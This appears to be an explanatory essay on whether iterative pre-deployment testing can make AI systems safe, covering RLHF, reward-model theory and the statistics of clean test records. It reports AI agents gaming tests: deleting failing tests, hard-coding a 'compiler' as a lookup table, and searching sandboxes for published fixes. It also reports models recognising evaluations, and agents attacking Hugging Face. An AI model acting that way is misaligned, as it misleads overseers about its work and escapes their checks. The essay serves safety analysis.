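# Can iterative testing before deployment make an AI system safe?

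## What is tested before deployment, and what "safe" could mean

Iterative testing is the cycle of training, testing, repairing and retesting an AI system before release. It is the usual way developers get chatbots and coding assistants to behave acceptably, and they have also defended it as a research method. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described an "iterative, empirical approach" of trying to align highly capable systems (get them to do what their developers and users intend), learning what works and what doesn't, and refining the methods. How much confidence the cycle can justify depends on what goes into it and on what people mean by "safe".

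### Training against a reward model

Tests before deployment evaluate a policy, which is the trained system seen as a rule that chooses an output or action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the output is the next reply. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools over many steps, so its situation also includes the files it has opened and the results of the commands it has run.

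A language model fresh from its initial training only continues text. Turning it into a useful policy usually takes three more stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of this process, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, on 33,000 prompts to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Given a prompt and an output, the reward model returns a single number.

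The last stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. No human looks at these answers during training. The algorithm usually also penalizes the policy for moving too far from the starting model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training then increases the average of r(x, y) − β·d, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for output y to prompt x, d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

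Contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times as large. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But the reward model only approximates what people want. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" at large. The model estimates those preferences from a limited number of comparisons. Three of the reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) agreed with human judges on 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of comparisons kept out of training. People also make mistakes. A contractor who misses a bug in a tidy-looking patch will rank it highly, and a reward model trained on that ranking will tend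 to score similar patches highly too.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward without completing the intended task. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. Instead of cleaning, the robot could disable its own vision so that it finds none. This requires no malice. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that the reward specifies the objective only in part, and training reinforces whatever satisfies the reward, including shortcuts as well as real solutions.

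### One cycle, with a coding agent

A developer might want to release an agent that fixes bugs in other people's software. Gui describes the standard training material, in which each task consists of a snapshot of a code repository from before a known fix, the bug report, and hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent reads the report, opens files, runs commands and then submits a patch.

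The developer first has to choose a reward. The simplest is the share of tests passed, so a patch that passes six tests out of ten earns 0.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this because a test suite can't be fooled, assuming the tests are well written. The argument depends almost entirely on that assumption. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) point out that tests taken from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the bug. They trained a reward model to read the agent's whole run and estimate the chance that the agent resolved the bug.

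A reward model needs testing before anyone trains against it. It is usually scored on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of runs that were not in its training data and for which the better run is already known. Shum and colleagues used 32 runs on each of 500 tasks and measured whether the reward model picks a correct run out of several attempts, whether it ranks correct runs above incorrect ones, and whether a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of being correct. They added the last two measures after finding that two early reward models were about equally good at picking the best run, yet one supported steady training and the other made training collapse.

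The developer uses the reward to train the policy over thousands of tasks, then looks at how it behaves. Much of this testing happens in simulated scenarios, which are invented tasks with simulated users or tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the behaviours the company looked for in its GPT-6.2 models: bypassing an explicit denial, concealing the obstacle that stopped the agent from finishing, destroying things, exposing sensitive data, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. For the bug-fixing agent, a scenario might include a test that it cannot make pass, to see whether it reports the problem or deletes the test without saying so.

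The developer should also check the work itself against tests that the agent has never seen. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run one set of tests as often as they liked. For a database, these visible tests checked each type of query feature separately, while a hidden set combined the features, as the written specification required. Every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but hidden scores were lower, sometimes drastically. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of memorised test inputs. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by roughly 27 percentage points or more for every tenfold increase in program size, though the relationship is loose (R² = 0.21).

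Zhao and colleagues count the entire gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because an agent that makes an honest attempt but builds parts that don't fit together will also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The gap counts against release whatever its cause. Giving the agent more rounds to revise its code against the visible tests did not reliably close the gap, and the severe cases often got worse. These rounds did not involve a developer retraining a model, but the warning also applies to anyone who keeps making repairs against the same tests.

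Developers also test constraints. A constraint is a limit on behaviour, separate from the reward, that the developer enforces in training or through a separate mechanism when the system runs. The bug-fixing agent might have no internet access, no access to files outside its working directory, and a requirement to ask before running any command that isn't on an approved list. Testing these limits means observing what happens when an agent tries to get past them. Gui gave agents hard bugs to fix in a sealed environment (a sandbox) with the network blocked and the repository's later history removed. Most models still searched for the published fix, in the repository's internal storage and across the disk. The sandbox held, but the policy's tendency to search for the fix would matter a great deal behind a weaker constraint. A developer who recorded only whether the sandbox held would have missed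 that tendency.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a tougher version of the same check, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside its training systems. OpenAI now warns against relying on sandboxing alone because its agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Suppose the tests reveal that the agent deletes tests it can't pass. The developer could fix this in several ways. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. They include cleaning the training data, by hand and with AI agents, so that training stops rewarding the exploit, and adjusting the graders to penalise attempts at it. The developer could also remove the agent's permission to edit test files.

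After a repair, developers run all the tests again. The old tests show whether the fault has gone and whether anything else has got worse, and new ones guard against a repair that fits only the old tests. The reward model may change too. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new policy. In production, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the preference data, the evaluation prompts, the safety policies and the reward models. This makes progress harder to judge, because a higher score in the fifth round may mean that the policy is better or that training has fitted it to the test.

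OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The review may draw on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer then decides whether to release the system, restrict it, put it through another round of testing or hold it back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer also largely decides what risk is acceptable. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no established mechanism for validating that judgement before release.

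### Three claims that go by the name "safe"

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". This describes a kind of work, so no test result could confirm or refute it. At release, calling a system "safe" has to make some claim about the system itself. It could mean at least three things, which need very different evidence.

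The most modest claim is that known failures have become rarer. For example, the bug-fixing agent might have deleted inconvenient tests in 8% of simulated tasks before the repair and in 0.5% afterwards (invented numbers). To support this claim, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same tests under the same conditions, and also on variants not used in the repair. Iterative testing routinely produces this kind of evidence, but the evidence doesn't cover faults that nobody has written a test for.

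A stronger claim specifies the failure rate in expected use, for example that the agent will destroy a user's data in fewer than one task in 100,000. To support it, the developer needs a definition of failure, a large number of tasks, and a sample that resembles what users will actually ask for. Scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour can't establish this rate by themselves, because nobody knows how often such situations come up in real work. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports the same limit for AI agents that search for faults in other models, since the faults they find do not show how often a fault occurs in practice. Even an agent that met this target could destroy data nine times a day if it handled a million tasks daily.

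"Safe" could also mean that no catastrophic failure will occur, even in new conditions or from a system that behaves differently under test. No finite number of passed tests can establish this, though a single counterexample would refute it. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment and that developers therefore rely on proxies. Support for such a strong claim has to include reasons why the failure could not happen, or why something would stop it in time. An assessment that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, is carrying out at OpenAI illustrates such reasons. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failure) do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it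 during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Only the second is a pre-deployment test result in the ordinary sense. Even if all four claims held, a catastrophe could still happen by accident or by some route nobody thought of.

### Where tests and use come apart

An AI system is used many more times than it is tested, so testing can easily miss a rare fault, even if every test perfectly matches real work. Bengio and colleagues stress that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, since bugs often evade detection, particularly when testers have limited access or resources.

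The tests may also differ in kind from the situations the system meets in use, a problem called distribution shift. Amodei and colleagues imagined their robot learning cleaning strategies in an office and then using them on a factory floor. The bug-fixing agent might do well on open-source repositories with clear bug reports, but a customer might then use it on a hospital's billing code, connected to a live database. Running ten times as many open-source tests would do little to fix this mismatch. Even ordinary requests can differ from the tests. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted customers' prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. They concluded that the public datasets of the day did not reflect how people used their models.

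The remaining gap arises when a system responds to being tested. This requires evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises it is being tested, whether or not it acts on that recognition. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real deployment. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results measure how it behaves under test. Running more tests that are equally easy to recognise will make that measurement more precise, but won't show how the model behaves in deployment.

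Several kinds of evidence bear on how far iterative testing can close these gaps. Theorems establish what follows if certain assumptions hold, for instance about the accuracy of a reward model. Statistical methods use the number of passed tests to calculate an upper limit on a failure rate. In controlled experiments, researchers vary the reward model, or plant a fault and see whether the tests find it. Simulations show what an agent does in an invented situation. Forecasts that developers check after release come closest to a direct trial of the method. Case reports document what testing caught or missed in particular systems, but usually don't indicate how typical the case was. Claims about systems more capable than any that exist today rest mostly on argument.

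## Theory: what an accurate reward model does and does not guarantee

A policy can give terrible answers even if it was trained with a reward model that scores nearly every answer correctly. Whether this happens depends on how wrong the reward model is, which outputs its test data covered, and how hard the developer optimises against it.

### Error and regret

Suppose each answer y has a true quality r*(y) between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives it a score r̂(y). The reward model's expected error is the average of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² over answers from the same source as its test data, usually the policy before it was trained against the reward model. The trained policy's regret is J(π*) − J(π), where J is a policy's average true quality, π is the trained policy and π* is the best policy available. A developer can test the reward model before training the policy, but it is the policy's regret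 that affects users.

An invented example shows how a reward model can be accurate on average and still give a worthless answer the highest score. The original model's answers range evenly in quality from 0 to 0.9, and the reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 of them exactly right. The remaining one is worthless, like a patch that deletes the failing test, but it gets a score of 1, above every good answer. The expected error is 0.001. Given two random answers, this reward model would score the better one higher 99.8% of the time, far more often than the real reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* did.

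The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest score. It returns an overrated answer whenever at least one of the n is overrated, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.45 |
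| 16 | 1.6% | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 98.2% | 0.02 |

The best possible average is 0.9, so regret is 0.07 at n = 16 and 0.88 at n = 4,000. Quality peaks at about 31 answers and then falls. The reward model and its test error are the same in every row.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a general version of this. Their upper limit on regret has two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows like √(n × error), because a larger sample is also more likely to contain an overrated answer. They also constructed cases in which regret grows as fast as the second term. They warn that in practice it may be impossible to know at what n regret starts to rise, especially for an individual prompt.

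### How low the error has to be

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a limit that also covers trained policies. The gap between score and true quality, averaged over the policy's own outputs, is at most C × √error. The coverage factor C is 1 if the policy's outputs are distributed like the reward model's data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that were rare in that data.

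The proof rewrites the average gap over the new policy's outputs as a weighted average over the old data. Each output's weight is how many times as often the new policy produces it as the original model did. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors. In the example, a policy that always gives the worthless answer gives it 1,000 times as often as the original model did, so C is √1,000. Multiplying C by √0.001 gives a bound of 1, the entire scale. The actual gap is also 1, since the policy gets a score of 1 for answers worth 0.

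Training tends to make C large where the reward model is wrong, because an answer can score well either by being good or by being overrated. A serious mistake about a common answer would raise the test error, so a reward model with a low test error can be badly wrong only about rare answers, but training can make those answers common.

A low enough error guarantees low regret, provided the data give every possible answer some minimum probability. Suppose that minimum is one in 1,000. If the expected error is below one in ten million, no score can be off by more than 0.01, because a larger mistake on even the rarest answer would push the average over the limit. The highest-scoring policy then has regret of at most 0.02, because the reward model can underrate the best policy by at most 0.01 and overrate the chosen one by at most 0.01.

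But for any fixed level of error above zero, there is some data distribution in which a disastrous answer is so rare that the reward model can get it completely wrong and stay within that error. Fluri and colleagues present both halves of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) and call low error combined with high regret an error-regret mismatch.

Developers of language models are much closer to the second situation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, put the number of possible token sequences (strings of words and word fragments) in their setting at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰. At least one must have a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, and no test set could establish an overall error low enough to rule out a large error on that sequence.

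A better way of choosing answers doesn't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues showed that for any method that samples and scores answers, there are cases where regret is at least ¼ × √(K × error). K is how many times more often, on average, a good policy gives its answers than the original model does. If the original model rarely produces good answers, the developer has to trust scores for kinds of answers on which there is little data.

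The expected error is also hard to measure. It compares scores with true quality, which developers typically can't observe from people's choices between pairs of answers, as Tang and colleagues note. Developers can observe accuracy on comparisons, but Wen, Lou and colleagues found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to very different regret.

### Can a flawed score at least rank policies correctly?

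A developer might settle for a reward model that assigns inaccurate scores but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. Raising the score could then never lower true quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward with this property unhackable. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some policy π above another policy π′ while the true reward ranks π′ above π.

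They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because leaving out one room can create ties but can't reverse the owner's preferences.

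This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, and another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy scores higher on the attic-and-bedroom proxy, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, by 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks no policy above another. This follows because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions point in different directions, some small change will raise one and lower the other, and randomising allows small changes in every direction.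 The result still holds even if we compare only policies with nearly the best proxy scores, so training well doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem applies to language models because they choose their words by sampling from probabilities.

Useful unhackable proxies exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition that the original proof left out, to exclude lists whose behaviour varies along only a single line. The existence of such proxies is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing between five finished candidates, but it doesn't show that the developer's own score is unhackable.

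The same paper extends the impossibility result to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, a simulator that responds differently from the real environment will rank some pair of policies backwards, unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks none of them. For simulators, limiting the comparison to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee a useful exception. The paper also derives a safe planning horizon for a relaxed version of the condition, so a simulator can be more trustworthy on short tasks than on long ones.

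### Penalties for drifting, and heavy tails

The usual protection is the penalty β·d for moving away from the starting model, where d is normally the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the running example, when β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the score minus this penalty gives worthless answers about 2% of the time, and its average quality is 0.78, up from 0.45. When β = 0.02, the maximising policy gives worthless answers 87% of the time, and average quality falls to 0.11. So the penalty helps if it is strong enough, but the right strength depends on mistakes the developer hasn't found.

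Kwa and colleagues identified conditions under which the penalty fails even when the policy barely changes. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. The errors have heavy tails if their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light tails otherwise.

Suppose a policy tries to raise its average score by at least 10 by producing outputs with errors above some huge value t in a fraction 10/t of cases. Suppose also that the errors are heavy-tailed, with an original chance of 1/t³ of exceeding t. For t = 1,000, the policy has to produce such errors in 1% of cases, and d is about 0.15. For t = 1,000,000, it has to do so in only one case in 100,000, and d is about 0.0003. As t grows, the score gain stays at 10 or more while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the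 errors are instead light-tailed, with an original chance of e⁻ᵗ, d stays at about 10 however large t is.

With heavy tails, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying almost identical to the starting model. If true quality has light tails, such a policy will be no better than the starting model on average. This is the "catastrophic Goodhart" of the title, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that depends on the details of training.

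They also proved a positive result. If errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and quality has a light tail but no upper limit, then as the penalty weakens, the best policy reaches arbitrarily high true quality. Independence is a demanding assumption, because errors can average out to zero at every level of quality and still depend on quality. A reward model could, for example, judge very good and very bad answers perfectly and make errors only on mediocre ones, overrating them as much as it underrates them. A search for extremely high scores would still select mediocre answers if the errors vary enough, because only those can be overrated.

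To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They also searched for inputs that would fool the larger model. Using the best one 1% of the time would give a policy a d of 13.35 and raise its average score by less than 0.03, far too little to justify so large a d. These results are reassuring about the tails, but the search couldn't cover every possible input, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably do depend on quality.

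Keeping scores within fixed limits also prevents the heavy-tailed failure. It doesn't prevent the ordinary kind, which occurs in the running example even though scores there never exceed 1. Fixed limits can also distort the objective. For example, an agent that trades shares under a capped reward gets no extra penalty when a loss goes far beyond the limit.

### Worst cases and real reward models

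These results describe worst cases, so a proof that some reward model with an error of 0.001 leads to disaster doesn't show that a typical one will. In the running example, the reward model puts all of its error on one kind of answer and ranks that kind first. If the same error were spread evenly, every score would be off by about 0.03, and the highest-scoring policy would have regret of at most about 0.06. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that training would never encounter. For example, it hardly matters that a dishwashing robot's reward would undervalue a solution to climate change, because the robot is very unlikely to find one while learning to wash dishes.

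*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this objection and requires less of the proxy, which need only correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. It counts optimisation as hacking only if the true reward ends up below that policy's level. In the running example the correlation is about 0.99, and training with β = 0.02 counts as hacking. The paper proves that optimising such a proxy with a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. The penalty depends on the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions, and it uses a distance measure (χ²) that weighs large increases in rare behaviour more heavily than KL does.

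This condition is much closer to one a developer could hope to meet, but it guarantees only a better average. The policy trained with β = 0.1 is much better than the original model on average, yet it gives worthless answers over twenty times as often. If each of those answers deleted a customer's database, few people would call the policy safe.

Another reply, from *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), is that true quality on a numerical scale may not mean much when people only ever compare answers. The paper instead measures a reward model by how often it gets comparisons wrong, and a policy by how often its answers beat the original model's. By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method, which helps explain its popularity. Too large an n still leads to reward hacking, so the paper proposes a variant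 that penalises answers the original model was unlikely to give. The variant's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

Coverage is probably the most useful assumption for iterative testing, because developers can improve it. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's outputs brings the reward model's data closer to what the policy now does. Further training changes the policy again, so the developer has to keep collecting. Tang and colleagues also show that mismatches can multiply. A coverage factor of 3 from unfamiliar prompts and one of 10 from changed answers allow an overall factor of up to 30. New comparisons on the old prompts address only the mismatch from changed answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for the repair cycle itself. If the reward model is linear, the best policy according to the repaired reward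 does no worse, by the true reward, than the reference policy, but it could still cause rare disasters.

Developers can also test the trained policy directly. The theorems on error and coverage limit what tests of the reward model can show about a policy that doesn't exist yet. Once it exists, people can judge its outputs, and a policy that gave worthless answers 87% of the time would fail almost immediately. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. Direct testing only works if the judges can recognise a worthless answer, which they won't do if they make the same mistake as the reward model.

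Adding a constraint doesn't solve this problem if the constraint is also learned. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to block dangerous actions, and it wrongly allows one dangerous action in a thousand. If the actions it allows earn a high reward, training will favour them, and the classifier's excellent test score will be a poor guide to how often the trained policy gets past it. Laidlaw and colleagues argue more generally that constrained training moves the difficulty from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints. A hard limit, such as a disconnected network cable, doesn't depend on a learned score, so it can't fail in this way, though it can fail in others.

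## Statistics: what a clean test record proves

A developer who judges a trained policy's outputs directly doesn't have to trust the reward model, but can judge only a limited number of outputs. Suppose the judges recognise every failure, the test sessions are a random sample of what users will do, and the policy passes every test. The policy may still fail in use, and the number of tests determines how often it could plausibly do so.

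### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the policy fails in any one session. If sessions are independent, the probability of n clean sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean record unlikely, so the developer can rule out every p that would give a clean record less than some small probability, usually 5%. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n. Rounding gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean sessions at about 3/n.

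A million clean sessions therefore give an upper bound of three failures per million. If users then run 100 million sessions, the number of failures may well be zero, but the test record can't rule out 300. One failure in the million test sessions would raise the bound to about 4.7 per million.

The rule also gives the number of tests required to support a target failure rate. To show that the bug-fixing agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 100,000, the developer needs 300,000 clean tasks. To lower the upper bound to one failure in 100 million sessions, the developer needs 300 million clean sessions, three times as many as the claim covers. The same limit applies to replaying old conversations with a new model.

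Real test sets usually prove less than this, because their prompts aren't independent. People write many of them from the same few templates, and a model that handles one prompt safely tends to handle its near-copies safely. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey sampling. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the developer should divide the number of prompts by 3.4. A set of 520 prompts then carries about as much information as 153 independent ones.

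The tests may also differ from real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test sets may be closer to what attackers send. But without reason to think that the tests resemble real use, a clean record sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real use, because every failure could occur in situations the tests don't cover.

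### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

The rule of three doesn't give the probability that a system is safe, because that also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Kaur handles this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the system has an unacceptable failure rate, p_u. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate, p_s, which Kaur usually sets at half of p_u. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

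Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the new odds that the system is unacceptable are the old odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the test result is no evidence either way, and if Λ is 0.1, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1% and the acceptable rate 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 gives Λ = 0.073, and someone who started at even odds should put the probability that the system is unacceptable at about 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and that probability is still about 44%. A clean result would be surprising from a system that fails on 1% of prompts, since it would normally fail about five of the 520, but a system that fails on 0.1% would pass them all more often than not.

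| Unacceptable failure rate | Chance that such a system passes 520 prompts | Factor by which a clean result cuts the odds | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

The last column gives the n at which Λ falls to a target τ, which is approximately −ln(τ)/(p_u − p_s). Kaur bases τ on the stakes. If releasing an unacceptable system would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the system is equally likely to be either before testing, τ should be 0.01. Reaching that target takes 915 clean prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

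The same formula gives the lowest failure rate that a test of a given size can usefully check for. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the largest feasible test and requires only that a clean result halve the odds that the system is unacceptable. Solving for p_u gives 0.693/(100,000 × 0.5), or about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, even 100,000 clean trials wouldn't halve the odds. Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the most it can shift belief within a fixed testing budget.

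The boundary depends far more on the number of trials than on the choice of hypotheses. Comparing the unacceptable system with one that never fails, instead of one that fails half as often, only halves the boundary, while running ten million trials lowers it a hundredfold. Running that many may be realistic for short chats, but it is much harder for coding tasks that take an agent several hours.

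A developer can save trials by checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are conclusive. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows that this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. That saving is useful, but it can't make up for a test that is too small by a factor of a hundred. The paper also finds that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

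### Tests that tell safe systems from unsafe ones

A fixed list of prompts is a fairly weak test because even an unacceptable system passes most of them. A skilled red-teamer, who adapts each attempt to what the system just did, may do far better. Let q₁ be the probability that the red-teamer makes an unacceptable system fail during a campaign, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable system. For each independent campaign in which the red-teamer finds nothing, Λ is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

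Kaur gives invented figures to show how much this can matter. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one campaign that finds nothing cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. A fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same when the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. But if q₀ is 0.85, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than that single one. If the two probabilities are equal, a failed campaign is no evidence of safety, because the red-teamer was just as likely to break a safe system as an unsafe one. The strength of the evidence depends on how well a test separates the two kinds of system, and neither the number of trials nor the attack's success rate measures that.

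A developer can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a model known to have the fault. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their procedures catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If a red-teamer sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, the developer must count them as one campaign rather than a hundred trials.

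Even a good estimate of q₁ applies only to faults like the one in the reference model. A procedure might catch nine in ten models that leak passwords but never catch one that quietly corrupts backups. The estimate will also be too high if the new model recognises tests and behaves better in them than the reference model did.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met the same problem with conventional software decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, which is over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

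Butler and Finelli then asked whether testing and repair could reach that level faster. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six recorded stages as researchers removed its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and generously assumed that it would continue. On that trend, researchers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Across the six programs in the experiment, estimates for that last step ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

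The one exception was a program that runs only once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, which would need just 16 days of testing. Chatbots and agents don't benefit much from this exception. A developer can test thousands of copies in parallel, but customers also use thousands at once, so use accumulates quickly too.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with essentially no information about the failure rate, the probability that a system will run without failure for a further period t after a clean period t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance that the next thousand will be clean, and a million clean sessions give only about a 1% chance that the next 100 million will be.

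Littlewood and Strigini also showed why repair brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, while total testing time rose from 6,380 units to 74,364. A nearly fourfold improvement therefore took almost twelve times as much testing. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of execution.

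A developer's good track record gives only limited assurance about its next release. If past releases were comparable and all n of them succeeded, an observer who started with no information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight safe releases, the chance that the ninth is safe would be 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because successive products are rarely as similar as the formula assumes.

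The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation paper by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States were killing about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. This figure again comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

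In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even ten million autonomous miles would be too few for statistical conclusions about safety. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, depending on the claim.

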